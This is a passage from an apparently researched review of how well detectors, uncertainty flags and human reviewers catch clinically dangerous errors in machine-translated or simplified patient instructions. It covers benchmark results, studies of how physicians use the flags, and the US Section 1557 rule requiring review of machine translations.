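The gap between MCCs of 0.94 and 0.51 is too large to come from the different shares of faulty translations in WMT-21 and SynCED-EnDe. A detector that caught 90% of errors and passed 95% of good translations would have an MCC of about 0.85 on both. The 0.94 may be slightly too high, since the other scores published with it fit an MCC of about 0.90, but using 0.90 instead would hardly narrow the gap.

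A better explanation is that inserted errors follow patterns that a model can learn. Training raised GPT-4o-mini's score on WMT-22 from 0.43 to 0.92. When WMT's organizers trained a detector on errors from the same software, it found 90% of the altered translations, compared with COMET's 16%. They warned that the task is easy for a model trained this way and encouraged competitors not to use the training data.

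The LLMs needed hardly any training on SynCED-EnDe, so its errors must be fairly obvious. According to *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), the dataset's builders had LLMs recheck every label three times, then verified the 1,000 test pairs by hand. This checking makes the labels more consistent, but it may also have favored errors that LLMs recognize easily.

WMT-21 contains subtler changes of meaning, and its labels are noisier. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the low scores, because Al Sharou and Specia's translators agreed substantially about critical errors in similar comments, though in other languages. The training data may be partly responsible, since only 8,000 of the 171,511 training pairs came from WMT-21, while 155,511 came from WMT-22.

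AskQE, the question-and-answer check, also separated minor from critical errors much better when GPT-4 had inserted them than when they were real. For a hospital, 0.51 is therefore a more realistic guide than 0.94, at least for these models. The LLMs date from 2024 and 2025 and were told to answer with a single word. Today's models would probably do better, especially if they could compare the two texts step by step.

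Hospitals that can't send text to an outside company may want a detector that runs on their own computers. Chopra and colleagues tested models with fewer than two billion parameters, one of which took about 0.4 seconds per translation on a laptop. The best model had an MCC of 0.88 on SynCED-EnDe but only 0.39 on WMT-21. The smallest models often missed wrong names and numbers, so a hospital that uses one should also keep the simple number rules.

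### Medical errors without a source text

In some medical benchmarks, a detector must find errors in a single text, with nothing to compare it against. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one such benchmark, *MedErrBench*, in English, Arabic and Chinese, mostly from medical exam questions. They wrote the correct answer into one version of a clinical note and a plausible wrong answer into another. Their ten error types include diagnosis, treatment and drug errors.

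The best models were 78% accurate in English, 75% in Chinese and 71% in Arabic at detecting whether a note contained an error. Finding the faulty sentence was harder, and the best result in Arabic was 51%. Models trained on medical text did not consistently do better than general ones.

The benchmark has no severity labels, and it tests medical knowledge rather than faithfulness to a source. It is relevant to mistakes in the source itself. For example, a detector with medical knowledge might notice that a mistyped dose is unusual. At these accuracy levels, the detector could prompt someone to recheck the dose but couldn't replace a pharmacist.

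Farrow and colleagues tested LLM graders in September 2026. They had one LLM answer medical questions and another insert a single error into each answer, using 13 error types that included wrong doses, wrong timing and missing precautions. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

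An LLM then graded both versions against a list of criteria. The researchers measured how often the original received the higher score, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = (originals that scored higher + ½ × ties) ÷ number of pairs

The best result on any of three benchmarks was 0.599, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and ties were the most common outcome. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, were among the errors the graders detected least, although the reviewers agreed that these errors mattered.

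The main weakness was in the criteria. People writing criteria for an open question can't foresee every number an answer might get wrong, whereas someone listing critical details can take the numbers from the source.

The team also checked each statement in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs where the graders had given both versions the same score, this detected about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged at least one statement in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals.

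### Errors in simplified texts

The closest benchmark for simplification comes from the 2026 SimpleText competition at CLEF, a European series of evaluation campaigns. Competitors had to find sentences with unwanted extra content in simplified medical research summaries. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, reports that the AIIR Lab team had the top macro F1 score, 0.82, and that his own system scored 0.81. Macro F1 gives equal weight to performance on faulty and correct sentences and has a maximum of 1.

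Condrey trained a small entailment model on 350,000 labeled pairs of source and simplified sentences. Kumar and colleagues' small model did little better than chance on paraphrased summaries, so training on the task may make a large difference. Condrey's model may also have learned patterns specific to the systems that wrote its training sentences.

The scores combine five types of error that aren't equally dangerous. Three are leaked instructions, repeated content and failed generation, which a reader would often notice without help. A fourth is extra content that the source does support. The most dangerous type is "ungrounded injection", added content with no basis in the source, such as "with food" in the medicine sheet. A combined score of 0.82 doesn't measure how many of these additions a detector finds. The task also doesn't cover omissions.

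*PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller list of errors. GPT-4 summarized 500 medical abstracts for four kinds of reader, from laypeople to medical experts, and two physicians corrected the 2,000 summaries. The 11 error types include wrong definitions, inaccurate synonyms ("painkillers" for anti-inflammatory drugs), omissions and exaggerated conclusions. In a check of 420 sentences, the physicians' labels agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.992). The physicians had first practiced together on 32 summaries, a step other projects could copy.

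*PERCS* can help a reviewer decide what to look for, but it is limited as a test for detectors because the published records contain the corrected summaries, not GPT-4's faulty drafts. Its error categories also don't reflect severity. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" and changing "800 patients" to "80 patients" are both "entity errors", although only the first could cause an overdose.

### How many alarms are right

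Even a good detector can raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose one has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of the faulty translations, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of the good ones. On the 17,280 WMT-22 pairs, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 856 | 95 | 951 |
| Good | 816 | 15,513 | 16,329 |
| Total | 1,672 | 15,608 | 17,280 |

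Only 856 of the 1,672 alarms would be right, or about 51%. For a sensitivity s, a specificity t and a share p of faulty texts, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = s × p ÷ [s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)]

A detector whose flags are right only half the time can still be useful, because a reviewer would find 90% of the errors by reading less than 10% of the translations. The 95 faulty translations that the detector passed are a more serious problem than the false alarms, because people may never look at them again.

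The results depend heavily on how often the translation system makes errors. The next table shows results for the same imaginary detector at the shares of faulty sections that Martos and colleagues found in Seattle, and at a hypothetical 1% for a better system.

| Translation | Faulty sections | Alarms that are right | Passed sections that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
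| Spanish | 7% | 58% | 0.8% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 93% | 7% |
| Somali | 92% | 99.5% | 55% |

As translation improves, a larger share of the alarms are false, and reviewers may start to ignore them. In Somali, nearly every alarm would be right, but more than half of the sections the detector passed would still contain a clinically impactful error, so the detector can't make such a poor translation system safe. A hospital therefore needs to measure the translation system's error rate in each language before it can interpret the detector's results.

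### What remains untested

The comparisons in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* cover only English to German. WMT's competitions included a few other pairs, and its *Results of the Quality Estimation Shared Task 2021* lists Chinese, Czech and Japanese. None of the critical error datasets covers Somali, Vietnamese or Haitian Creole, languages for which a detector would be especially useful. A model that can hardly translate a language may also be bad at finding translation errors in it.

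Another gap is that the benchmarks use Wikipedia comments, news, exam questions and research abstracts, which differ from a discharge sheet full of doses and abbreviations. The critical error datasets also present one sentence at a time, so they can't test whether a detector catches a time limit that has moved from one sentence to another. DELEGATE-52 tests whole documents, but its scores measure damage to the content, not the potential for harm.

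None of these benchmarks contains consent forms or public warnings. Dangerous errors in those texts are often changes in degree, such as calling a common complication "rare" or using a word for "warning" that sounds too mild. A detector trained to spot wrong names and numbers might miss both.

Nigatu and colleagues' translations into Amharic and Tigrinya could be the basis of a better benchmark. They contain real errors in hospital and public health texts, and the team has already labeled how dangerous the errors are.

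## Showing which substitutions are uncertain

A flag marks a passage whose meaning may have changed and shows how. A yes-or-no alarm on a translated leaflet instead leaves the author to find the error, often in a language they can't read. A flag doesn't correct the text, so someone has to notice it, understand it and be able to act on it.

### What to flag, and who can settle it

A rewriting assistant should flag source words with more than one possible meaning, terms with no close equivalent, changes to numbers or to the strength of an obligation, and anything it left out. On the medicine sheet, "pass" and "stools" are ambiguous. Changing "Do not drive" to "Avoid driving" would weaken the instruction.

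The person who wrote the instructions can settle most uncertain substitutions. Wu and colleagues found that one tool, translating instructions about bleeding in pregnancy into Albanian, had rendered "dates" as appointments. The writer knows what "dates" meant and could clarify it in seconds. A patient who reads "appointments" can't recover the original meaning, and a warning that the word is uncertain would only confuse them further.

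Flagging an uncertain substitution for readers makes sense when they can act on the flag. Wu and colleagues' translators wanted the names of medicines to stay in English so that patients could identify them at the pharmacy. A note such as "Ask the pharmacist about this line" also gives the patient something to do, unlike a general notice that a machine translated the text.

### Signals a system can use

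Word probabilities are the cheapest signal, because the model computes them anyway. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks* (2025) describes a tool that displays them, along with several ways of averaging them over a text. One is the geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in the translation. Like other averages, this one can hide a single low value. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.98 and one has 0.05, the result is still 0.84, so a tool for safety texts should also show the lowest token probabilities.

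A low probability doesn't always signal a mistranslation. When translating "Do not drive for 24 hours" into Spanish, a model might give *conduzca* a probability of 0.50 and *maneje* 0.45 (these numbers are invented). Both words mean "drive", so the instruction is the same with either.

Comparing repeated outputs can avoid this problem if the software groups them by meaning instead of wording. With qᵢ as the share of outputs in group i, the disagreement is:

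H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

If six of ten translations use *conduzca* and four use *maneje*, all ten mean the same thing, so H is 0. If seven forbid driving and three mention the conduction of heat, H is 0.88, close to the maximum of 1 for two meanings. Calculating H requires ten translations instead of one, plus a reliable way to decide which ones mean the same thing.

A third signal comes from a separate model that predicts error spans, the words that are probably wrong. It learns from translations in which people have marked the errors. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, compared one such model, xCOMET, with a signal based on the translation model's own uncertainty. To estimate this uncertainty, they ran each translation through the model ten times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much each word's probability varied.

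They then checked the highlights against the edits of professional translators who had not seen the highlights. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts.

| Source of highlights | Highlighted text that translators edited: Italian | Edits that fell in highlights: Italian | Highlighted text that translators edited: Dutch | Edits that fell in highlights: Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 6% | 18% | 16% | 19% |
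| Model's uncertainty | 11% | 37% | 22% | 31% |
| xCOMET | 14% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Agreement among earlier translators | 18% | 55% | 28% | 40% |

Both automatic signals did better than chance, but each found less than 40% of the edited text. The trained model was not clearly better than the signal that needed no training. Edits are an imperfect measure of error, though, since translators also change things for style. Even highlights marking text that at least two of three other translators had changed covered only about half of the edits.

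The study's results for serious errors look much better. The team had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, and the uncertainty signal highlighted all of them in both languages. This probably overstates how well the signal would detect a model's own mistakes. Because a person inserted the planted errors into the model's output, the model would tend to assign them lower probability than mistakes it had generated itself.

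An LLM can also state its confidence in words. The prompts in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) ask an LLM to list the doubtful parts of a translation or to rate its certainty about each word. The word-by-word prompt tells the model to ignore omissions. That limit is sensible for a test of single words, but it excludes the kind of error that worries hospitals most.

The software flags a glossary miss when, for example, the source contains "drive" and the Spanish contains neither *manejar* nor *conducir*, however confident the model was. The glossary has to include forms such as *maneje* and *conduzca*, or the software will flag correct sentences. It may also flag a good regional term. After one reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", Carreras Tartak's team suggested adding the patient's nationality or dialect to the prompt, and a glossary could use the same information.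 There seem to be no published figures on how many glossary misses in patient instructions are real errors.

Failed questions, where the source and the back-translation give different answers, are the easiest signal for an author to interpret. But in the AskQE tests, they tracked the severity of real errors only weakly. On planted errors, Ki and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.87 between AskQE and xCOMET scores, so passing both checks is weaker evidence than passing two independent checks would be.

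### Why a confident model can be wrong

A word's probability measures how well it fits what the model learned in training, so a word can be probable and still be wrong for this patient. Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. If ten repeated outputs all contained "insecticide", the measured disagreement between them would be zero.

The uncertainty signal can also fail to show ambiguity. A model might give *conducción* a probability of 0.95 as the translation of "driving", which would hide the word's second meaning.

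When a rewrite omits something, there is no word to mark as uncertain. If it drops an instruction not to drive, every remaining word may be correct and highly probable. A mistyped dose that is translated faithfully won't be flagged as uncertain either. Low uncertainty is therefore not a reason to skip checking a critical detail.

### Forms of flag

Suppose a translation of the medicine sheet renders "Avoid driving for 24 hours" as "Evite la conducción durante 24 horas". This example is invented, but translating "driving" as *conducción* was the only clinically significant error in the pilot study that gave Claude's translations to emergency patients. The table shows six ways to flag this and other problems on the sheet.

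| Form | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Evite la **conducción** durante 24 horas | The author may not be able to read the marked word |
| Original term in brackets | ibuprofeno (ibuprofen) | Helps a pharmacist more than a patient who reads no English |
| Two alternatives with the difference stated | "*Manejar* means to drive. *Conducción* can also mean conduction of heat." | The explanation may itself be wrong |
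| Question to the author | "When do the 24 hours begin?" | Someone must answer before the patient leaves |
| List of omissions | "Missing: do not drive for 24 hours" | Automatic checks overlook many omissions |
| Refusal to rewrite | "Not translated: the sentence about black stools. Call an interpreter." | The patient may go home without the warning |

For *conducción*, showing the two alternatives is most useful, because an author who knows no Spanish can see at once that the patient needs the word for driving a car. Putting "driving" in brackets would help a relative who reads English, but not a patient who doesn't. Refusing to translate a passage makes sense when nobody on duty can resolve the uncertainty, provided an interpreter is available.

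DeepL, a commercial translation service, already has a feature that asks users about things such as multiple meanings, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). DeepL's *Clarify* page presents it for translation between English and German. Asking the right number of questions was evidently difficult, as a research scientist at DeepL recalls that feedback on prototypes showed where the system asked needless questions or missed necessary ones. DeepL gives no figures for either.

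### How physicians used two kinds of warning

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports the first careful test with clinicians. In it, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese judged Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions. For each sentence, they decided whether they would give the translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Three bilingual physicians had already established which translations were adequate and how dangerous the others were.

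All the physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 35 saw each sentence again with a back-translation, and 30 saw it with a quality label. The labels came from a version of COMET that needs no human translation for comparison. There were three labels: the meaning was consistent with the source, the translation kept most of the meaning, or the translation missed significant parts of the meaning.

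The main measure was an average score that combined correctness with confidence. A correct decision earned c ÷ 5 points, where c is the confidence rating, and a wrong one lost the same amount, so a confident mistake lowered the average more than a hesitant one. The quality-label group improved from 11.2% to 19.6% of the best possible score. The back-translation group barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.6%.

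The back-translation group did better on dangerous translations, however. Here are the shares of physicians who made the right decision on four sentences:

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| No drinking or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
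| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality labels explain much of the difference. Two of the nine translations that carried a moderate or higher risk were labeled as having consistent meaning. Both high-risk translations had the middle label, for translations that keep most of the meaning. A sentence may keep most of its meaning even when one wrong word makes it dangerous.

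The cutoffs between the labels were also very close together. On a scale from −1 to 1, a score above 0.101 got the best label and a score below 0.072 got the worst. The team had set these cutoffs using 125 sentences from simulated conversations between doctors and patients, so the cutoffs may not have suited written instructions.

Back-translation has the opposite weakness. Physicians who used it did worse on adequate translations, perhaps because the second translation added new errors. As in the AskQE simulation, the main measure counts a wrongly rejected sentence the same as a wrongly accepted one.

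The physicians had more confidence in the quality labels than in Google Translate as an aid (2.6 against 1.6 out of 5). When asked what they wanted, they most often chose a simple indicator of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medical error categories. The simple indicator is risky because if it marks a wrong translation as correct, it gives the physician no sign of a problem.

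The setting was also artificial. The researchers told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to ignore legal risks. This may have made the physicians more willing to hand over a doubtful translation.

### Newer tests of highlights and comparisons

*Should I Share this Translation?* describes a similar experiment from 2025 with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. They decided whether each of 20 translated sentences about COVID-19 was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor, first on their own and then with one of four kinds of help. Half the translations were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

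| Kind of help | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation by an LLM | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Highlighting was the only kind that didn't significantly improve decisions. The highlights appeared on the Spanish text, which participants couldn't read, and when xCOMET found nothing, participants saw a message that the AI had detected no errors. They also found highlights the most tiring.

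The LLM's explanations led more participants to abandon a correct answer than any other aid did, a form of over-reliance. Yet participants rated them just as helpful as back-translations and question tables. A hospital that chose a tool based on staff preference could easily choose the wrong one.

The question table did best, although its lead over back-translation was not statistically significant. The published standard errors match those for about 360 independent decisions per group, but each group consisted of about 18 people making 20 decisions each. The differences may therefore be less certain than the paper's tests suggest. The sentences came from ContraTICO, so GPT-4o had planted the errors. Even with help, most groups recognized good translations better than bad ones.

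Highlights might work better for people who can read the translation. In *QE4PE*, 24 professional translators corrected texts with or without highlights. Those with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted critical errors. But most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called them a distraction. Two-thirds of the translators who used highlights were slower with them on medical abstracts, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators spend a long time checking terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix a highlighted fault of style quickly.

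Highlights also changed how much translators edited. Those working into Italian edited the same text more than twice as much with highlights as without, while those working into Dutch edited a third less. Highlights can therefore lead people to change wording that was already fine, or to neglect the text around them.

These experiments support giving authors something to compare in their own language, and they are a reason not to rely on highlights in a language the author can't read. Nobody appears to have tested stated alternatives, bracketed terms or lists of omissions with people who write patient instructions, so advice to use them rests only on reasoning. The experiments also don't cover patients. *Should I Share this Translation?* points out that back-translation would not suit someone who reads only the target language.

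### When people stop looking

Clinicians often dismiss warnings from hospital software. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions. It also describes a medical center where each admission produced an average of 48 alerts, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

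Too many false alerts can lead people to dismiss alerts automatically. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding alerts as a habit that can lead clinicians to miss a true warning. In a British study cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied on self-reports, and the nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts.

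Users can dismiss an alert without ignoring it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes this point, and *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* provides an example. Doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in kidney patients, but the most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a reasonable response. A translation tool should therefore record both how often authors dismiss flags and why.

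Medicine alerts are only an analogy, since they interrupt a clinician who is doing something else. But the translators in *QE4PE* reacted similarly, and some stopped using the highlights and checked every sentence instead. One remedy is to rank the flags. In the Colorado study that Lammert describes, reviewers separated errors that could change what a patient does from ambiguous wording and from faults of style. A tool could show such errors first and leave out faults of style.

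### When a flag is worth a look

A simple rule is to flag a passage when:

p × H > c

Here p is the chance of an error, H is the cost of the harm it could cause, and c is the cost of having someone check. The numbers below are all assumed, including the $2 of staff time for each check.

| Passage | Chance of error | Cost of harm | p × H | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not drive for 24 hours" | 1% | $20,000 | $200 | Yes |
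| "5 mg" | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20 | Yes |
| A clumsy phrase for "by mouth" | 20% | $5 | $1 | No |

A tool that ranked passages by uncertainty alone would put the clumsy phrase first because it is the most likely to be wrong, even though it is the least worth checking.

A check is worth its cost when the chance of error exceeds c ÷ H. For the driving ban, that threshold is $2 ÷ $20,000, or 0.01%. No current uncertainty signal can establish that the risk is that low. Sarti and colleagues' Italian results imply that highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered 37% of the text that translators edited and about 15% of the rest. If the same rates applied to critical errors, an initial 1% risk would rise to about 2.4% for highlighted text and fall only to about 0.7% for text without a highlight. Someone should therefore check every critical detail, whether or not it is highlighted. Uncertainty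 signals are more useful for deciding which other passages to check and in what order.

The rule also assumes that checking a flagged substitution will reveal the error. If s is the probability that it does, the condition becomes p × s × H > c. For an author who knows no Spanish and sees only a highlighted Spanish word, s may be close to zero, which would make the flag useless however likely the error is. Adding a plain English explanation could raise s enough to make the flag useful.

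Showing too many flags lowers s for all of them. Suppose one sheet in 50 contains a serious error that would cost $20,000. One tool shows three flags per sheet, which cover 90% of these errors, and the author catches 90% of the errors they cover. Its average benefit per sheet is 0.02 × $20,000 × 0.9 × 0.9, or $324, minus $6 for checking the three flags, which leaves $318. A second tool shows 20 flags per sheet and covers every error, but the author tires and catches only 60% of them. Its average benefit is $240, minus $40 for checking the flags, which leaves $200, or $118 less than the first tool.

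These figures are also assumed, and the answer depends on how quickly attention falls. The author would still have to catch about 90% of the errors with the second tool for it to match the first. A hospital could measure the fall in attention by planting a few known errors in test leaflets and counting how many its authors catch with different numbers of flags.

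## Human review and the decision to release

Checks and flags show where a rewrite may be wrong, but someone still has to correct it and take responsibility for giving it to a patient. For a translation, that person is usually a professional translator, who edits the machine's draft in a step called post-editing.

### What post-editing adds

Brewster and colleagues also timed post-editing in their study of 20 discharge instructions, which averaged 75 words. One set of linguists corrected ChatGPT-4o's translations, and other linguists from the same company translated the English from scratch. Post-editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, and translating from scratch took 16.8 minutes. Raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the version translated from scratch 28.4% of the time.

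| Language | Post-editing (minutes) | New translation (minutes) | Overall quality of post-edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | Similar to professional |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | Better |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | Better |
| Simplified Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | Similar |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | Better |

In Armenian, post-editing raised the average quality score from 2.4 to 3.9 out of 5, above the professionals' 3.6. But it saved less than two minutes per text, which was not a statistically significant difference. Repairing a bad draft can evidently take almost as long as translating from scratch.

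The Somali result is harder to explain. ChatGPT-4o's Somali was also poor, yet the linguists corrected it in under four minutes. The corrected texts matched the professional translations for meaning but scored lower for adequacy and fluency, and raters chose them slightly less often (38.3% against 42.5%). The drafts may have needed only a few important corrections, or the linguists may have accepted too much of them as written, so a hospital should review the text again when someone corrects a poor draft very quickly.

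These results are averages and preferences, so they don't show how many post-edited texts still contained a dangerous error. They also leave out the time texts spend in a company's queue. Hospitals commonly wait days for a translation that takes 17 minutes to write, so saving ten of those minutes won't help much unless a translator is available when the patient is ready to leave.

### What reviewers miss

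Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more reliably than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a pediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either built from the usual template or drafted by an open-weight LLM and reviewed by a clinician. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with an AI draft.

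The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). Wrong expansions may be harder to spot because they appear where the reader expects a technical term, while an invented statement may clash with what a clinician remembers of the visit. "MS", for example, can stand for morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and both look normal in a list of medicines. Writing abbreviations out in the source would remove this risk before review.

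Evaluators judged that none of the discrepancies in the final records would have serious consequences. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%. The clinicians had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted only edits would have concluded that its review was working well.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians in Seoul wrote notes on 50 past cases and, after an hour's break, edited an LLM's drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the least experienced left it in. This was only one error, and it should have been easier to spot because all six had just written up the same case themselves.

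The drafts also left something out in six cases. More than half of the physicians' own notes on those cases omitted the same item, which suggests that most of the omissions were minor. However, the audit did not check whether the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts. They might not have noticed the omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, describes omissions as particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognize what is absent. But it also cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

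Physicians also seem to adopt the wording of the drafts they edit. In Seoul, the edited notes overlapped more with the LLM's drafts than with what the same physicians had written an hour earlier (0.83 against 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1). Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. A small randomized trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, found less benefit. Reviewing a draft saved about a minute per discharge summary, though the difference could have been due to chance, and referral letters took longer with a draft.

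### How good a reviewer has to be

If a share p of a system's sections contain a clinically impactful error, and reviewers correct a share s of those sections, the share of faulty sections that patients receive is:

p × (1 − s)

This assumes that reviewers add no errors. The table applies the formula to the Seattle error rates. The middle column shows the share of the machine's errors that reviewers would have to correct to match the professionals' error rate. The last column uses a much stricter target, errors in 1.2% of sections, which would give an average document less than a 5% chance of containing an error.

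| Language | Faulty sections before review | Needed to match professionals | Needed to reach 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 0% | 83% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 66% | 97% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 62% | 98% |
| Somali | 92% | 86% | 99% |

A reviewer who caught 82% of the errors, as the clinicians did with unsupported statements, would do better than the professionals in Vietnamese and Chinese but fall just short in Somali. If the reviewer caught only 27%, the clinicians' rate for abbreviations, about two-thirds of the Somali sections would still be faulty. These rates come from clinicians reading notes in their own language, so we can't use them to predict how well translators would do. But they show that human review provides little assurance unless we know how bad the draft was and which errors the reviewer tends to miss.

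Reviewing most translations also takes both clinical and language knowledge. A clinician usually can't read the translation, and a translator may not know that a small change to a dose is dangerous. The clinician can therefore write the list of critical details, and the translator can check each item against the finished text.

### The American rule on machine translation

In the United States, reviewing certain machine translations is a legal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health reform law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health programs, including discrimination based on national origin. Its regulations treat language as part of this. The current text is on eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

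- The patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access depend on the text.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of these conditions is enough, and discharge instructions, medicine directions and consent forms will nearly always meet at least one. Brewster and colleagues misquote the last condition as "non-technical" language, which is itself a small semantic drift. They cite a government report for the wording, so the mistake may not be theirs.

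A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing both languages, be able to translate without changes, omissions or additions, and follow professional ethics. In *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organizations, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office for Civil Rights warns that employees' own word about their language skills is not sufficient, so a hospital can't meet the requirement by relying on a nurse who says they know Spanish.

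The rule binds HHS's own programs, the insurance marketplaces and organizations that receive federal money for health programs. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) concludes that this includes virtually everyone in the health care system, from hospitals and clinics to insurers and nursing homes. But this clause concerns translation between languages. It doesn't require anyone to review an LLM's plain-English version of a consent form, even if that version leaves out a serious risk.

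The HHS letter also describes an exception for emergencies. If a paramedic has to treat someone at once and no other language help is available, using machine translation may be reasonable, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. An ordinary busy evening probably wouldn't count as such an emergency. Where the rule doesn't require review, HHS advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter gives HHS's interpretation of the rule and does not itself bind the public.

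The requirement is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulations insofar as they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists every affected provision, and the translation clause, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), is not among them. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination.

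In March 2025, President Trump signed an order making English the official language of the United States, and in July the attorney general sent federal agencies a memo on how to apply it. According to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025), the Department of Justice encouraged agencies to reduce non-essential multilingual services and to use AI for the translations they still needed. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the order and memo apply only to federal agencies. They don't change the duties of hospitals that receive federal funds.

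Patients can sue in some circumstances, or complain to HHS, which may investigate. A hospital would then need to show who reviewed the text. Dynamic Language's *The machine translation guardrail in Section 1557* warns that most organizations can't tell from their records which translations a human reviewed. The company sells translation services and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible.

### When the alternative is no translation

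Critics of mandatory review argue that it avoids faulty translations by leaving patients with no translation at all. They can cite *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which found that of 100 patients at a Boston hospital who preferred a language other than English, only 8 received their written instructions in that language.

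The 8% is a rough guide even for that hospital. The team picked 20 patients from each of five language groups, so the sample doesn't reflect how many patients speak each language. Four of the 20 Spanish speakers received a translation, compared with one of the 20 Vietnamese speakers. The records date from 2017 to 2022, before LLMs were in common use, and cover patients leaving general medicine wards. Another study, *Unveiling the gaps*, found that 55% of emergency department patients who preferred another language received instructions in it.

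The next table combines these two shares with the Seattle results for whole documents to show what would happen to 100 families under three policies. A translation is faulty if it has at least one clinically impactful error, and sound otherwise.

| Language | Unreviewed machine translation for all 100 | Professional translation for 55 | Professional translation for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 76 sound, 24 faulty | 49 sound, 6 faulty | 7 sound, 1 faulty |
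| Vietnamese | 18 sound, 82 faulty | 34 sound, 21 faulty | 5 sound, 3 faulty |
| Simplified Chinese | 12 sound, 88 faulty | 23 sound, 32 faulty | 3 sound, 5 faulty |
| Somali | 3 sound, 97 faulty | 37 sound, 18 faulty | 5 sound, 3 faulty |

The case for releasing machine translations depends on the language. In Spanish, machine translation gives more families a sound translation than either of the other policies, but in Somali it gives fewer than a service that reaches only 8 families in 100.

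It also depends on how a faulty translation compares with an English sheet that the family can't read. Let q be the chance that a translation is faulty, B the average benefit of a sound one and L the average harm of a faulty one, both compared with the English sheet. Releasing the translation is better than withholding it if:

(1 − q) × B > q × L

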